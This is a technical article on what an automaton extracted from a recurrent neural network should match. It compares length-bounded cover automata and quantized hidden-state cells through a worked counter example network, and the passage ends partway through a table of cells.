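# Defining what an automaton extracted from a neural network should match: input-length bounds and quantized hidden states

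## Why an extracted automaton needs a defined target

Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that reproduces the behavior of a trained neural network. It applies most directly to recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) dates the idea to around 1990. Researchers had noticed that recurrent networks and finite automata both step through a space of states, which is continuous in the network and discrete in the automaton, and began to group nearby hidden states into automaton states. An automaton with five states can be drawn on a page, and standard algorithms can compare it with another automaton in polynomial time.

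A fact about the automaton carries over to the network only where the two agree. Extraction therefore needs a target, the behavior the automaton has to reproduce. The choice of target can greatly change the result. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, studied a transformer trained on nested brackets. An earlier method, which queried the network only on well-matched bracket strings and counted everything else as rejected, produced an automaton with 2 states. When da Silva and Yovine let the learning algorithm also query the network on ill-matched strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states.

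### Networks and automata as acceptors

An acceptor is a network or automaton that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Its language is the set of strings it accepts. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) defines a recurrent acceptor with four parts: an alphabet, an initial hidden state h₀, an update function g and a readout f. The network reads a string a₁a₂…a_N one symbol at a time, computing h_t = g(h_{t−1}, a_t) at each step, and accepts if f(h_N) is "accept".

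For each fixed input symbol, g is a map from the hidden-state space to itself. The networks in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) have this form. A gating device sends the hidden state through one subnetwork if the next symbol is 0 and through another if it is 1, and a single threshold unit computes the answer from the final hidden state. Because the answer depends only on that state, two strings that lead to the same hidden state get the same answer, and they still do if the same suffix is added to both.

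A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has matching parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, an initial state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. Marzouk's *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) covers both devices with one definition, in which a DFA is a sequential machine with a finite state set and a yes-or-no output.

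Blair and Pollack extracted a two-state DFA over the symbols 0 and 1 from a trained network with two hidden units. The DFA starts in its accepting state, stays there on a 1, and moves to the rejecting state on a 0. It never leaves the rejecting state, so it accepts exactly the strings that contain no 0. The network's readout splits the reachable hidden states into an accepting and a rejecting region. The map for 1 sends each region into itself, and the map for 0 sends both into the rejecting region. The hidden state may move around within its region, but that movement doesn't change the network's answer, whatever input follows. The two-state automaton therefore matches the network on every input.

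A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same state and symbol, or none, and it accepts a string if at least one path through its states ends in an accepting one. *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) shows that a DFA can simulate any NFA by tracking the set of states the NFA could be in. If the NFA has m states, the DFA may need up to 2^m. In Moore's example, an NFA with four states accepts the strings whose third-to-last symbol is b, while a DFA needs eight states because it has to record which of the last three symbols were b's. NFAs matter for extraction because a region of hidden-state space often has more than one possible successor on the same symbol.

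### Prefix equivalence and the minimal automaton

Many different automata can accept the same language, so "the automaton for this language" needs a definition of its own. Take a language L and two strings u and v, and treat them as prefixes, the beginnings of longer strings. They are prefix-equivalent if every continuation gets the same answer after both:

u ~ v if and only if, for every string w, uw is in L exactly when vw is in L.

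The language of strings without a 0 has two classes under this relation, the prefixes that contain no 0 and the prefixes that contain at least one 0. Appending the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes yields equivalent prefixes, so the classes can serve as the states of a machine, with a transition from the class of u to the class of ua on symbol a.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as Moore presents it, a language is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts it, if and only if it has finitely many classes. The smallest DFA then has exactly one state per class and is unique up to the names of its states. Any larger DFA for the same language splits some classes across several states.

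The theorem defines the minimal automaton by the answers alone, regardless of what produces them. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* applies the same standard to extraction from networks, treating two states as the same only if they generate the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two hidden states that lie close together may still differ, because later symbols can drive them apart.

### Why the network may have no automaton

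The most direct construction uses the network's hidden states as the automaton's states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes running the network on every string, creating one state for each distinct hidden state it reaches, and recording which state each symbol leads to. If enough strings end in the same hidden state, every transition eventually leads to a state already created, and the construction stops with a finite automaton.

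However, a vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values, so the construction may never stop. A network could pass through infinitely many hidden states and still have only two classes of prefixes, in which case merging equivalent hidden states gives a two-state automaton. But if there are infinitely many prefixes such that, for any two of them, some continuation leads the network to different answers, then there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton matches the network.

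Blair and Pollack found signs of this in ordinary training. They trained seven small networks on sets of strings that automata with two to five states can classify. For three of the networks, the largest automaton they could extract was much bigger when they examined the hidden states on a finer grid. They regard this as strong empirical evidence, but not proof, that these three never arrived at a regular language, even after 10,000 passes through the data. They also suggest that a non-regular language may be the simpler way for a small network to fit its data.

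A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so every recurrent network that runs on one is already a finite machine, but the resulting automaton is useless in practice. With k bits per number and D hidden numbers, the construction of Bergsträßer and colleagues has 2^(kD) states, or about 10^96 for ten 32-bit numbers. Minimization might shrink this a great deal, but the result would still have to reproduce every effect of rounding.

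Accumulated errors of this general kind do change a network's answers. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory cell, to accept n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. It stayed correct up to n = 256, but then small errors in its imperfect counter added up, and for a range of larger n it rejected the correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. An automaton faithful to the running program would need states to represent this drift, whereas one for the intended language would omit it and so misdescribe the network.

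The choice of arithmetic is therefore part of the target. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) states its choice explicitly. Its proofs apply to a version of a circuit that uses exact real or rational arithmetic, and separate tests compare that version with the floating-point program.

### The counter example network

A network with a single hidden number is enough to show the whole difficulty. It reads strings of a's and b's. Let c be the number of a's read so far minus the number of b's. The network stores this count in squashed form, as

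x = c / (1 + |c|),

and starts at x = 0. Each step has three parts:

1. Recover the count: c = x / (1 − |x|).
2. Add 1 if the symbol is a, or subtract 1 if it is b.
3. Squash the new count again: x = c / (1 + |c|).

The network accepts if |x| is below 1/4 after the last symbol.

| Count c | Hidden number x | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accept |
| 1 or −1 | 1/2 or −1/2 | reject |
| 2 or −2 | 2/3 or −2/3 | reject |
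| 9 or −9 | 9/10 or −9/10 | reject |

On the string aabb, the hidden number takes the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, and the network accepts. The network rejects aab because the hidden number ends at 1/2. Every nonzero count gives |x| of at least 1/2, so the network accepts exactly the strings with equally many a's and b's, in any order.

Networks that keep a count in a single number are common in this literature. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) sets the weights of an LSTM by hand so that one memory value holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) shows that a linear recurrent network with a single cell can accept the same language, with opening and closing brackets in place of a and b. One of the two conditions necessary for this is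 a recurrent weight of exactly 1.

In both of those designs, the stored count can grow without limit. The squashing step of the counter example network instead keeps x strictly between −1 and 1, a range that finitely many small intervals can cover. As a result, the hidden numbers for large counts are close together near the two ends. For c of zero or more, the hidden numbers for c and c + 1 differ by 1/((c+1)(c+2)), which is 1/2 between counts 0 and 1 but only about 0.0001 between counts 99 and 100. Weiss and colleagues point out that squashed counters in general need infinite precision to count without bound, so the counter example network is an idealization that runs in exact arithmetic.

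The network's language is not regular, by an argument Moore gives for the language itself. If i and j are different, the prefixes aⁱ (a string of i a's) and aʲ are not equivalent, because appending bⁱ to both gives different results. The network accepts aⁱbⁱ, where the count is 0, but rejects aʲbⁱ, where the count is j − i, which is not 0, so |x| is at least 1/2. So the empty string, a, aa, aaa and so on all belong to different classes, and there are infinitely many classes.

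The classes correspond one-to-one with the values of c. Prefixes with the same count lead to the same hidden number, and if two prefixes have different counts, some continuation brings one count to zero but not the other. The minimal machine is therefore an infinite chain with one state per integer, where a moves up one state, b moves down one, and only state 0 accepts.

A finite automaton also makes a mistake on a fairly short string. Suppose it has m states. Two of the m + 1 prefixes from the empty string to a^m must lead to the same state. Call them aⁱ and aʲ, with i smaller than j. The automaton then gives aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ the same answer, although the network accepts only the first. The automaton is therefore wrong on a string of at most 2m − 1 symbols, so one with ten states fails by length 19.

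### Three candidate targets

The strongest target is agreement on **all inputs**, where the automaton gives the network's answer on every string. Any fact about the automaton's answers then also holds for the network's. No finite automaton meets this target for the counter example network. Even when a matching automaton exists, no general algorithm can confirm the match for recurrent networks in exact arithmetic.

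One possible target is for the automaton to agree with the network on every string of at most n symbols. Some automaton always meets this target, because every finite set of strings is a regular language. Agreement up to n does not determine the network's answers on longer strings. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses a bound of this type to unroll a text-generating model into a finite probabilistic machine, with a default limit of 20 steps. Sequences still unfinished at the limit go into a separate "truncated" state, and the error bound includes the probability of ending in that state.

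The target can be the network with its hidden states divided into cells. Each cell is a region of hidden-state space that counts as one state of the automaton, and a transition rule decides which cell follows on each symbol. The automaton then has to match this finite system, not the original network. In the example counter network, a cell that contains every positive count has two possible successors on b, because a count of 1 drops to zero while a count of 2 or more stays positive.

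How someone draws the cells strongly affects the outcome. Kolen demonstrates this with a point that moves around a circle at constant speed, while an observer records only which region it is in at regular intervals. If the circle has two regions, a population of such points moving at different speeds generates a language that can be described by a context-free grammar, the type that handles nested brackets. Dividing the circle into three regions makes the same motion generate a language that no context-free grammar can describe.

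*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compares a candidate automaton with a finite abstraction of the network, made by dividing up its hidden states, and refines one or the other when they disagree. Weiss et al. note that even full agreement with the abstraction does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network.

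The length bound and the cells therefore raise the same two questions. The first is how many states the automaton has, and whether it settles or keeps growing as n rises or the cells shrink. The second is which inputs the automaton is guaranteed to answer as the network does. A strong result about the automaton can leave the second question open. For example, in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted finite controllers from networks trained on arithmetic and on simulating Turing machines, and proved that the extracted controllers carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. The proof needs additional assumptions to cover the neural controllers themselves, and they support these assumptions with experiments.

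## Matching the network on inputs up to a fixed length

An automaton agrees with the network up to length n if it matches the network on every string of at most n symbols. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 such strings over the symbols a and b, or 524,287 for n = 18. Automata of many different sizes can match the network on all of them, so a precise definition of the target must also specify what the automaton may do with longer strings.

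The cut-off automaton is the smallest DFA that accepts exactly the strings of length at most n that the network accepts, so it rejects all longer strings. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, it is unique. A cover automaton also matches the network on strings of length at most n, but it may give any answer on longer ones. Santean, Campeanu and Yu (2001), in *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages*, proposed cover automata as a smaller way to store a finite language. To look up a word, one runs the automaton and checks that the word is no longer than the longest word in the language.

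In their definition, the length bound is the length of the longest word in the language. Ipate, Stefanescu and Dinca allow a larger bound in *Model learning and test generation using cover automata*. Extraction needs the larger bound because a network may accept no string of length n, and an automaton that agrees with it up to n must still reject every string of that length. The counter example network accepts no string of odd length, because such a string can't have equally many a's and b's.

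A cover automaton can be much smaller than the cut-off automaton. Ipate and colleagues consider strings of a's followed by b's, with at most k symbols in total. A cover automaton needs only three states: one for the a's, one for the b's, and a rejecting state for an a that comes after a b. The cut-off automaton has 2k + 1 states, or 37 for k = 18, because it must also count the symbols it reads.

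### The cut-off automaton of the counter example network

For the counter example network and n = 18, the cut-off automaton has 101 states. To count them, we can describe each prefix by its number of a's, i, and its number of b's, j. If i or j is above 9, no continuation leads to acceptance, because a balanced string with ten or more of either letter is at least 20 symbols long. All these prefixes therefore belong to one class, the dead state.

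The remaining prefixes have i and j between 0 and 9, which gives 100 pairs. Prefixes with the same pair are equivalent, because the pair determines both the count and the length. Prefixes with different pairs are never equivalent. If one prefix has the pair (i, j) and another has more a's, appending 9 − i a's and 9 − j b's to both turns the first into a balanced string of 18 symbols, which the automaton accepts. The second then has more than nine a's, so the automaton rejects it. If the pairs differ only in the number of b's, the same argument works with a and b exchanged. The total is 100 + 1 = 101, and for any even n it is (n/2 + 1)² + 1.

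The 100 live states form a ten-by-ten grid, where reading a moves one step right and reading b moves one step up. The empty string, ab and aabb lead to three different states, although the network's hidden number is 0 after each. The automaton separates them only because they are different distances from the length bound. Most of the 101 states therefore result from the choice of n and provide little information about the network.

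### Similar prefixes

A cover automaton can use the same state for the empty string and ab. The cut-off automaton distinguishes them only after 18 more symbols, which bring ab to length 20, and a cover automaton may give any answer on strings of that length.

Two prefixes u and v are similar if no continuation that stays within the bound tells them apart:

u ≈ v if and only if, for every w such that uw and vw both have at most n symbols, the network accepts uw exactly when it accepts vw.

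According to Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel (2005), in *Similarity Relations and Cover Automata*, this relation goes back to work on probabilistic automata by Dwork and Stockmeyer and by Kaneps and Freivalds. It differs from prefix equivalence only in ignoring continuations that are too long, but as a result it is no longer transitive. With n = 18, take the prefixes a⁹, a¹⁰ and b⁹:

- a⁹ and a¹⁰ are similar. At most eight symbols can follow a¹⁰, and eight b's are too few to balance either prefix.
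- a¹⁰ and b⁹ are similar for the same reason.
- a⁹ and b⁹ are not similar. Nine symbols can follow both, and the continuation b⁹ leads to acceptance after a⁹ and rejection after b⁹.

The prefix a¹⁰ is similar to both of the others because so little can follow it. Transitivity can fail only when, as here, the prefix that is similar to both others is the longest of the three. Suppose x, y and z are in order of length, with z the longest. Champarnaud and colleagues prove that if x is similar to y and y to z, then x is similar to z, and that if x is similar to both y and z, then y is similar to z.

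A prefix is minimal if no shorter prefix is similar to it. Two minimal prefixes can be similar only if they have the same length, so similarity is transitive among minimal prefixes and divides them into classes. Champarnaud and colleagues show that the smallest cover automaton has one state per class. The number of classes also equals the size of the largest set of prefixes in which no two are similar.

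### Four smallest cover automata for n = 18

In the example counter network, every prefix with count c is similar to the shortest prefix with that count, which consists only of a's or only of b's. If the count is above 9 or below −9, the prefix is also similar to a⁹. The 19 minimal prefixes are therefore the empty string, a through a⁹, and b through b⁹.

No two of these prefixes are similar. If we take any two and append to both the symbols that return the first one's count to zero, the network accepts only one of the resulting strings. Both strings have at most 18 symbols, because the prefixes and the continuation have at most nine each. An automaton that sent both prefixes to the same state would have to give both strings the same answer, so every cover automaton for n = 18 has at least 19 states.

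Two quite different automata reach this minimum. One is a capped counter with states −9 to 9. It adds 1 for a and subtracts 1 for b, but a step past either end leaves the state unchanged. The cap first matters at the tenth symbol or later, when at most eight symbols remain. Eight symbols can't bring the state back from 9 or −9 to 0, so the automaton rejects. The network also rejects, because its count has reached 10 or −10 and eight symbols can't bring that back to 0 either.

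The other automaton counts modulo 19 and accepts when the remainder is 0. In a string of at most 18 symbols, the count lies between −18 and 18, and the only multiple of 19 in that range is 0.

| String | Length | Network | Capped counter | Counter modulo 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a⁹b⁹ | 18 | accept | accept | accept |
| a¹⁹ | 19 | reject | reject | accept |
| a¹⁰b⁹ | 19 | reject | accept | reject |
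| a¹⁰b¹⁰ | 20 | accept | reject | accept |

Both automata are right on all 524,287 strings up to length 18, and both make mistakes at length 19. On a¹⁰b⁹, the capped counter misses the tenth a and returns to 0 one symbol too early. The counter modulo 19 wraps around to 0 on a¹⁹. It accepts every balanced string, so its only errors are accepting unbalanced ones. The capped counter also rejects some balanced strings, such as a¹⁰b¹⁰.

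There are exactly four smallest cover automata for n = 18. The 19 minimal prefixes must lead to 19 different states, and every transition between those states then has only one possible target, except for the symbol a in state 9 and the symbol b in state −9. The prefix a¹⁰ is similar to both a⁹ and b⁹, so a may lead from state 9 to either 9 or −9, and b may lead from state −9 to either of the same two states. In the capped counter, both transitions return to the state they started from. In the counter modulo 19, both lead to the opposite end. Each of the other two automata has one transition of each kind.

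Agreement on inputs up to length 18 gives no reason to prefer any of the four. Someone who extracted the capped counter might conclude that the network counts only to nine, and someone who extracted the other might conclude that it works modulo 19. Both conclusions are false, but no test within the bound would contradict either one.

### Merging similar states

To compute a smallest cover automaton, the standard method starts from any DFA that is correct up to n and merges similar states. Jeż and Maletti (2011), in *Computing All ℓ-cover Automata Fast*, describe the test with two numbers. The level of a state is the length of the shortest string that leads to it. The gap between two states is the length of the shortest continuation on which they give different answers. The states are similar if

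(the larger of the two levels) + (the gap) > n,

because the continuation that separates them then falls outside the bound for at least one of them.

In the 101-state cut-off automaton, the states reached by the empty string and by ab have levels 0 and 2 and a gap of 18. The sum is 20, so the two states are similar. The sum is also 20 for any other two live states with the same count. States with the same count lie on the same diagonal of the ten-by-ten grid, so each of the grid's 19 diagonals merges into one state.

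The dead state has level 10 and a gap of 9 to the state for a⁹, so it is similar to that state and, by symmetry, to the state for b⁹. It can be merged into either one. Since a¹⁰ and b¹⁰ both lead to the dead state, reading a in state 9 and reading b in state −9 will lead to the same state after the merge. Merging the cut-off automaton can therefore produce only the two mixed automata. Getting the capped counter or the counter modulo 19 requires a starting DFA in which a¹⁰ and b¹⁰ lead to different states, such as a counter modulo 101. The result thus depends on the starting DFA as well as on how the procedure breaks ties.

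The algorithms have become much faster. The original method of Santean and colleagues takes time proportional to m⁴ for m states, according to Champarnaud and colleagues. A 2002 algorithm by Câmpeanu, Păun and Yu takes time proportional to m², and one by Körner takes about m log m, the same order as ordinary DFA minimization.

Jeż and Maletti match Körner's running time with a simpler procedure that handles all length bounds at once. It computes a threshold for each state, and the smallest cover automaton for bound n keeps exactly the states whose threshold is at most n. For a counter modulo 101, state 0 is kept at every bound and the other 100 states have thresholds 1 through 100, one each. The cover automaton therefore gains one state each time n rises by one, until it has all 101.

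Someone extracting an automaton from a network usually has no DFA to start from. Ipate and colleagues adapted a standard learning algorithm to this situation. The learner queries chosen strings and records the answers in a table, with a special mark for strings beyond the length bound n. It compares two prefixes only on continuations that keep both within the bound, and it returns a smallest cover automaton. The method also requires checking each candidate against the network on strings up to length n, which can take a lot of computation.

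Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, look for the smallest DFA that accepts every string in one set, rejects every string in another, and may do either on all other strings. A cover automaton is the special case in which the two sets contain the accepted and the rejected strings up to length n. Deciding whether k states are enough is NP-hard in general, even when both sets are regular. One complication is that two states can be impossible to merge even though no single continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. This can't happen when the unconstrained strings are exactly those longer than n, which is why a smallest cover automaton is comparatively easy to compute from a DFA.

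### How much smaller cover automata are in practice

*Expected Compression Ratio for DFCA* (Câmpeanu, Moreira and Reis, 2011) compares cover automata with cut-off automata on random finite languages over two symbols, using 10,000 languages for each maximum word length from 3 to 13. On average, the cover automata were hardly smaller.

They then generated random DFAs with 20 states, each accepting an infinite language, and truncated these languages at lengths between 20 and 100. The smallest cover automata had 19.82 states on average. The cut-off automata averaged between 288.7 and 1,845.5 states, depending on the truncation length.

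A general argument explains the second result. If the language of an m-state DFA contains a string of length n, the cut-off automaton has at least n + 1 states, since it can't repeat a state while reading its longest word. The m-state DFA is itself a cover automaton, so the cut-off automaton is more than n/m times the size of the smallest cover automaton, and this ratio grows without limit as n rises. A random finite language has no such pattern for a cover automaton to use. A trained network that has learned some rule is probably closer to the truncated regular languages, for which the size of the cut-off automaton is a poor guide to the rule's complexity.

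### Automaticity

The automaticity of a language, A(n), is the number of states in its smallest cover automaton for the bound n. *Automaticity* (Shallit and Breitbart, 1994) introduced the name, though Trakhtenbrot and Karp had studied forms of the same quantity in the 1960s. A(n) never decreases as n increases, because an automaton that is correct on inputs up to length n + 1 is also correct on inputs up to length n.

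*Automaticity and Rationality* (Shallit, 2000) gives A(n) = n + 1 for every n for the language of strings with equally many of two symbols. The derivation above covers even n. For odd n, the largest set of dissimilar prefixes has one more member than for n − 1. With n = 19, for instance, nine symbols can follow a¹⁰, so it is no longer similar to a⁹ or b⁹.

| Length bound n | Smallest cover automaton | Cut-off automaton |
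|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 37 |
| 18 | 19 | 101 |
| 19 | 20 | 101 |
| 100 | 101 | 2,602 |

The cut-off automaton is the same for length bounds 18 and 19, because the network accepts no string of length 19. The cover automaton is larger for bound 19, because it must reject both a¹⁹ and a¹⁰b⁹.

The formula also gives a tighter bound than the earlier pigeonhole argument, under which a ten-state automaton must make a mistake on the counter example network by length 19. Since A(10) = 11, a ten-state automaton must already make a mistake by length 10. In general, an automaton with m states must make one by length m.

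Nondeterminism doesn't reduce the number of states needed for this language. Glaister and Shallit's *Automaticity III* gives a lower bound for NFAs that applies to a set of prefixes if each has a continuation that leads to acceptance after that prefix and rejection after all the others. If all the resulting strings stay within the length bound, an NFA needs at least one state per prefix. The 19 minimal prefixes for n = 18 meet this condition, so an NFA also needs 19 states.

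If the NFA instead has to accept the strings that the network rejects, eleven states are enough. The NFA branches from a start state into three counters, modulo 2, 3 and 5, and accepts if any counter ends on a nonzero remainder. A nonzero count divisible by 2, 3 and 5 has an absolute value of at least 30, so the NFA accepts every unbalanced string up to length 18. Swapping acceptance and rejection does not change the number of states a DFA needs.

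### Karp's theorem

No nonregular language has an automaticity that always stays far below that of the counter example network. By Karp's theorem, if a language is not regular, then

A(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n.

The proof uses a lemma of Edward F. Moore from the 1950s. If two DFAs with p and q states accept different languages, they disagree on some string of at most p + q − 2 symbols. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) contains the matching result for learning that inputs of length up to 2m − 2 are enough to identify a DFA with m states.

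Suppose the theorem is false for some nonregular language. Then A(n) is at most (n + 2)/2 for all n beyond some point. Since the language is not regular, A(n) grows without limit, so beyond that point there is a length r with A(r + 1) > A(r). Take a smallest cover automaton for r and one for r + 1. They agree on all strings up to length r. They must disagree on some string of length r + 1, since otherwise the smaller automaton would be correct up to r + 1 as well. By Moore's lemma, then,

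r + 1 ≤ A(r) + A(r + 1) − 2 ≤ (r + 2)/2 + (r + 3)/2 − 2 = r + 1/2,

which is impossible. Shallit uses the same argument for a related measure based on matrices, and notes that neither the 2 nor the 3 in Karp's bound can be improved.

One consequence is a gap in the possible growth rates. Glaister and Shallit point out that if A(n) grows no faster than some power of log n, the language is regular and A(n) is bounded. But the theorem holds only for infinitely many n, not for all n, so A(n) may stay small over long stretches between those lengths.

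### How fast automaticity can grow

At the other extreme, the number of states needed grows at most exponentially with n. With two symbols and n = 18, giving every prefix its own state takes 524,287 states, but many prefixes near the length bound can share a state. After 16 symbols, at most two more can follow, so a state only has to give the right accept-or-reject answers for seven continuations (the empty string, two of length 1 and four of length 2). There are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of answers. After 17 symbols there are 8 patterns, and after 18 there are 2. Separate states for all prefixes up to length 15, plus one state for each of these patterns, come to 65,535 + 138 = 65,673. No acceptor over two symbols needs more than this for n = 18. Shallit reports a general bound of about 2^(n+2)/n for two symbols and large n.

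A(n) can also grow faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, as a polynomial of any degree. For each k, Glaister and Shallit construct a language in which a string encodes k numbers as blocks of 0's and then has to repeat the same k blocks. An automaton has to store all k numbers until the repetition begins, and A(n) grows in proportion to n^k.

The number of states an acceptor needs to match the prime numbers on inputs of up to n digits grows exponentially with n if it reads them in binary from the last digit to the first. Shallit (1996) proved a lower bound in *Automaticity IV* that amounts to a constant times 2^(n/43). The first i digits read give the number's remainder modulo 2^i. For any two different odd remainders, adding the same further digits to both can make one number prime and the other composite, and the number of digits needed is at most proportional to i. The acceptor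 therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^(i−1) odd remainders once n is about 42 times i.

The 43 comes from what mathematicians could prove about primes in arithmetic progressions. Shallit says it is not the best possible value and that a heuristic model of the primes would lower it to just over 2. The proven bound doubles only once every 43 digits, so it is not useful for a test with n = 18.

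The direction of reading can determine how A(n) grows. Glaister and Shallit take the binary strings in which a 1 comes right after the first 2^k symbols, for some k. An automaton that reads from the left only has to track its position, so A(n) grows linearly. If the strings are reversed, the 1 is followed by exactly 2^k symbols, and the automaton has no way to determine how many symbols remain when it reads a 1. It therefore has to store a long stretch of recent input, which takes at least 2^(n/3) states for infinitely many n. An extracted automaton may thus be large because of the direction in which the network reads, even when the rule is simple.

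### Why a plateau proves nothing about longer inputs

For a regular language, A(n) levels off. If the minimal DFA has m states, that DFA is correct at every length, so A(n) never exceeds m. By Moore's lemma, it reaches m at length 2m − 3 or earlier. Conversely, if A(n) stays bounded for all n, the language is regular. However, extracting smallest cover automata for larger and larger n cannot establish that the network is a finite automaton, even if their size appears to stop growing, because it could grow again at lengths not yet tested.

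However, the test covers only finitely many values of n. For example, an acceptor over the single symbol a might accept exactly a¹⁰, a¹⁰⁰⁰, a¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and so on, with each length 100 times the last. *Automaticity II* (Pomerance, Robson and Shallit, 1995) gives an exact formula for A(n) over a single symbol. For this acceptor, A(n) is 12 for every n from 21 to 999, then 990 at n = 1,000. The 12-state automaton counts to ten, accepts there, and rejects everything longer. A test that stopped at n = 999 would have supported this automaton, even though it wrongly rejects a¹⁰⁰⁰ and infinitely many longer strings.

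The size of that jump is typical. The proof of Karp's theorem also shows that whenever A(n + 1) is greater than A(n), the two add up to at least n + 3. So if A(n) has stayed at 12 up to length 999, either the 12-state automaton matches the network at every length, or the next correct automaton has at least 990 states. The network's answers up to length 999 are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which one holds.

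Steady growth in automaticity is just as inconclusive. A network that counted modulo 101 would give the same answers as the counter example network on every string of up to 100 symbols. Its automaticity would also be n + 1 up to n = 100, but would then stay at 101 while the counter example network's kept rising. Using Moore's lemma to turn a plateau into a proof requires an upper bound on the number of states in the network's own minimal automaton, and that bound has to come from something other than the tested strings.

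## Matching the network after its hidden states are divided into cells

The network's answers on tested strings can't rule out a larger automaton. Its hidden states provide more information, because two prefixes that lead to the same hidden state get the same answers on continuations of every length. Dividing the hidden-state space into cells extends this idea to nearby vectors.

A full definition of the resulting finite system includes the cells, an accept or reject label for each cell, and a transition rule. The same network and cells can yield different automata if the transition rules differ.

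### Building the automaton

Most methods collect hidden states, group them into cells, connect the cells with transitions, and minimize the resulting automaton. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) sets out this sequence.

The hidden states can come from a search or from a sample. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses a search that starts from the initial hidden state and tries strings in order of length. If a symbol leads to an unvisited cell, that cell becomes a new state and the search continues from there. If the cell is already a state, the algorithm only records the transition and does not extend that string. The search stops when every state has a transition for every symbol, which must happen because the number of cells is finite.

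To sample transitions, one runs the network on a set of strings and records the hidden state after each symbol. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes less computation than a search, which becomes computationally demanding for large alphabets, but it gives a less consistent set of transitions. A sample can also miss transitions. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* therefore adds synthetic strings to the training strings, which on their own are very unlikely to show every possible transition.

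The simplest way to divide the space is a grid. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. A network with d units then has

q^d cells.

A network with ten units and two intervals per unit has 1,024 cells. Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight units and tried every q from 2 to 10, where q is the number of intervals per unit, so their grids had between 256 and 100 million cells. The search usually reaches only a few of these cells. In their worked example, a network with two units and q = 3 has nine cells, and the automaton uses six.

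Clustering places the cells where the hidden states are. The most common method is k-means, which chooses k centers and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, found k-means more reliable with a large k, such as 20. The number of clusters need not grow exponentially with the number of units, but someone has to choose it. Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017), in *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, take the smallest k for which the automaton agrees with the network on more than 99% of validation strings. Other methods, such as DBSCAN and OPTICS, look for regions where the sampled vectors are dense. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports no clear benefit from these two over k-means.

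All of these clustering methods assume that hidden states in the same cluster behave alike. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 1,350 networks trained on regular languages. They knew each language's minimal DFA, so they could label every hidden state with the state the DFA reaches after reading the same prefix. They scored each cluster by the entropy of its labels, from 0 if all its labels matched to 1 if they were spread evenly over all DFA states.

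A linear classifier given the labels could separate the DFA states perfectly in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks. Clustering, which doesn't use the labels, gave mixed results that depended on the method and the number of clusters. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications can't rely on the clustering assumption alone. They tested only regular languages, so their results are weak evidence about a network that counts without limit.

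Each cell then needs a label. Omlin and Giles label a state "accept" if the network's output unit is above 0.5. With q = 3, the middle interval of that unit runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so a single cell can contain both accepting and rejecting hidden states. An even q avoids this by making 0.5 a boundary. Cohen and colleagues label a cluster "accept" if the network accepts at least one string that ends there, so a single string can decide the label of a mixed cluster.

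The last step, minimization, merges states that accept exactly the same continuations. In Omlin and Giles's worked example, it reduces the six-state automaton to the four-state minimal DFA for strings that do not contain 000. Extra states are normal before this step. Muškardin and colleagues point out that even a network built by hand to encode a DFA forms a separate cluster for each combination of DFA state and input symbol. Minimization removes such duplicates but leaves the automaton's language unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong transition.

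### Two points in one cell, two different next cells

The example counter network stores its count c as x = c / (1 + |c|). If we define the cells by truncating x to two decimals (dropping all later digits), we get 199 cells, from −0.99 to 0.99. Truncating ten hidden numbers in the same way would give about 10²³ cells.

The network's arithmetic stays exact, and the truncated number is used only to name a cell. The network reaches 37 of the 199 cells. The table shows the cells for counts of zero or more, and the cells for negative counts mirror them.

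| Cell | Counts in the cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.66, 0.75, 0.80 | 1, 2, 3, 4 (one per cell) |
| 0.83, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88 | 5, 6, 7, 8 (one per cell) |
| 0.90 | 9 and 10 |
| 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.92 | 12 and 13 |
| 0.93 | 14 and 15 |
| 0.94 | 16 to 18 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 23 |
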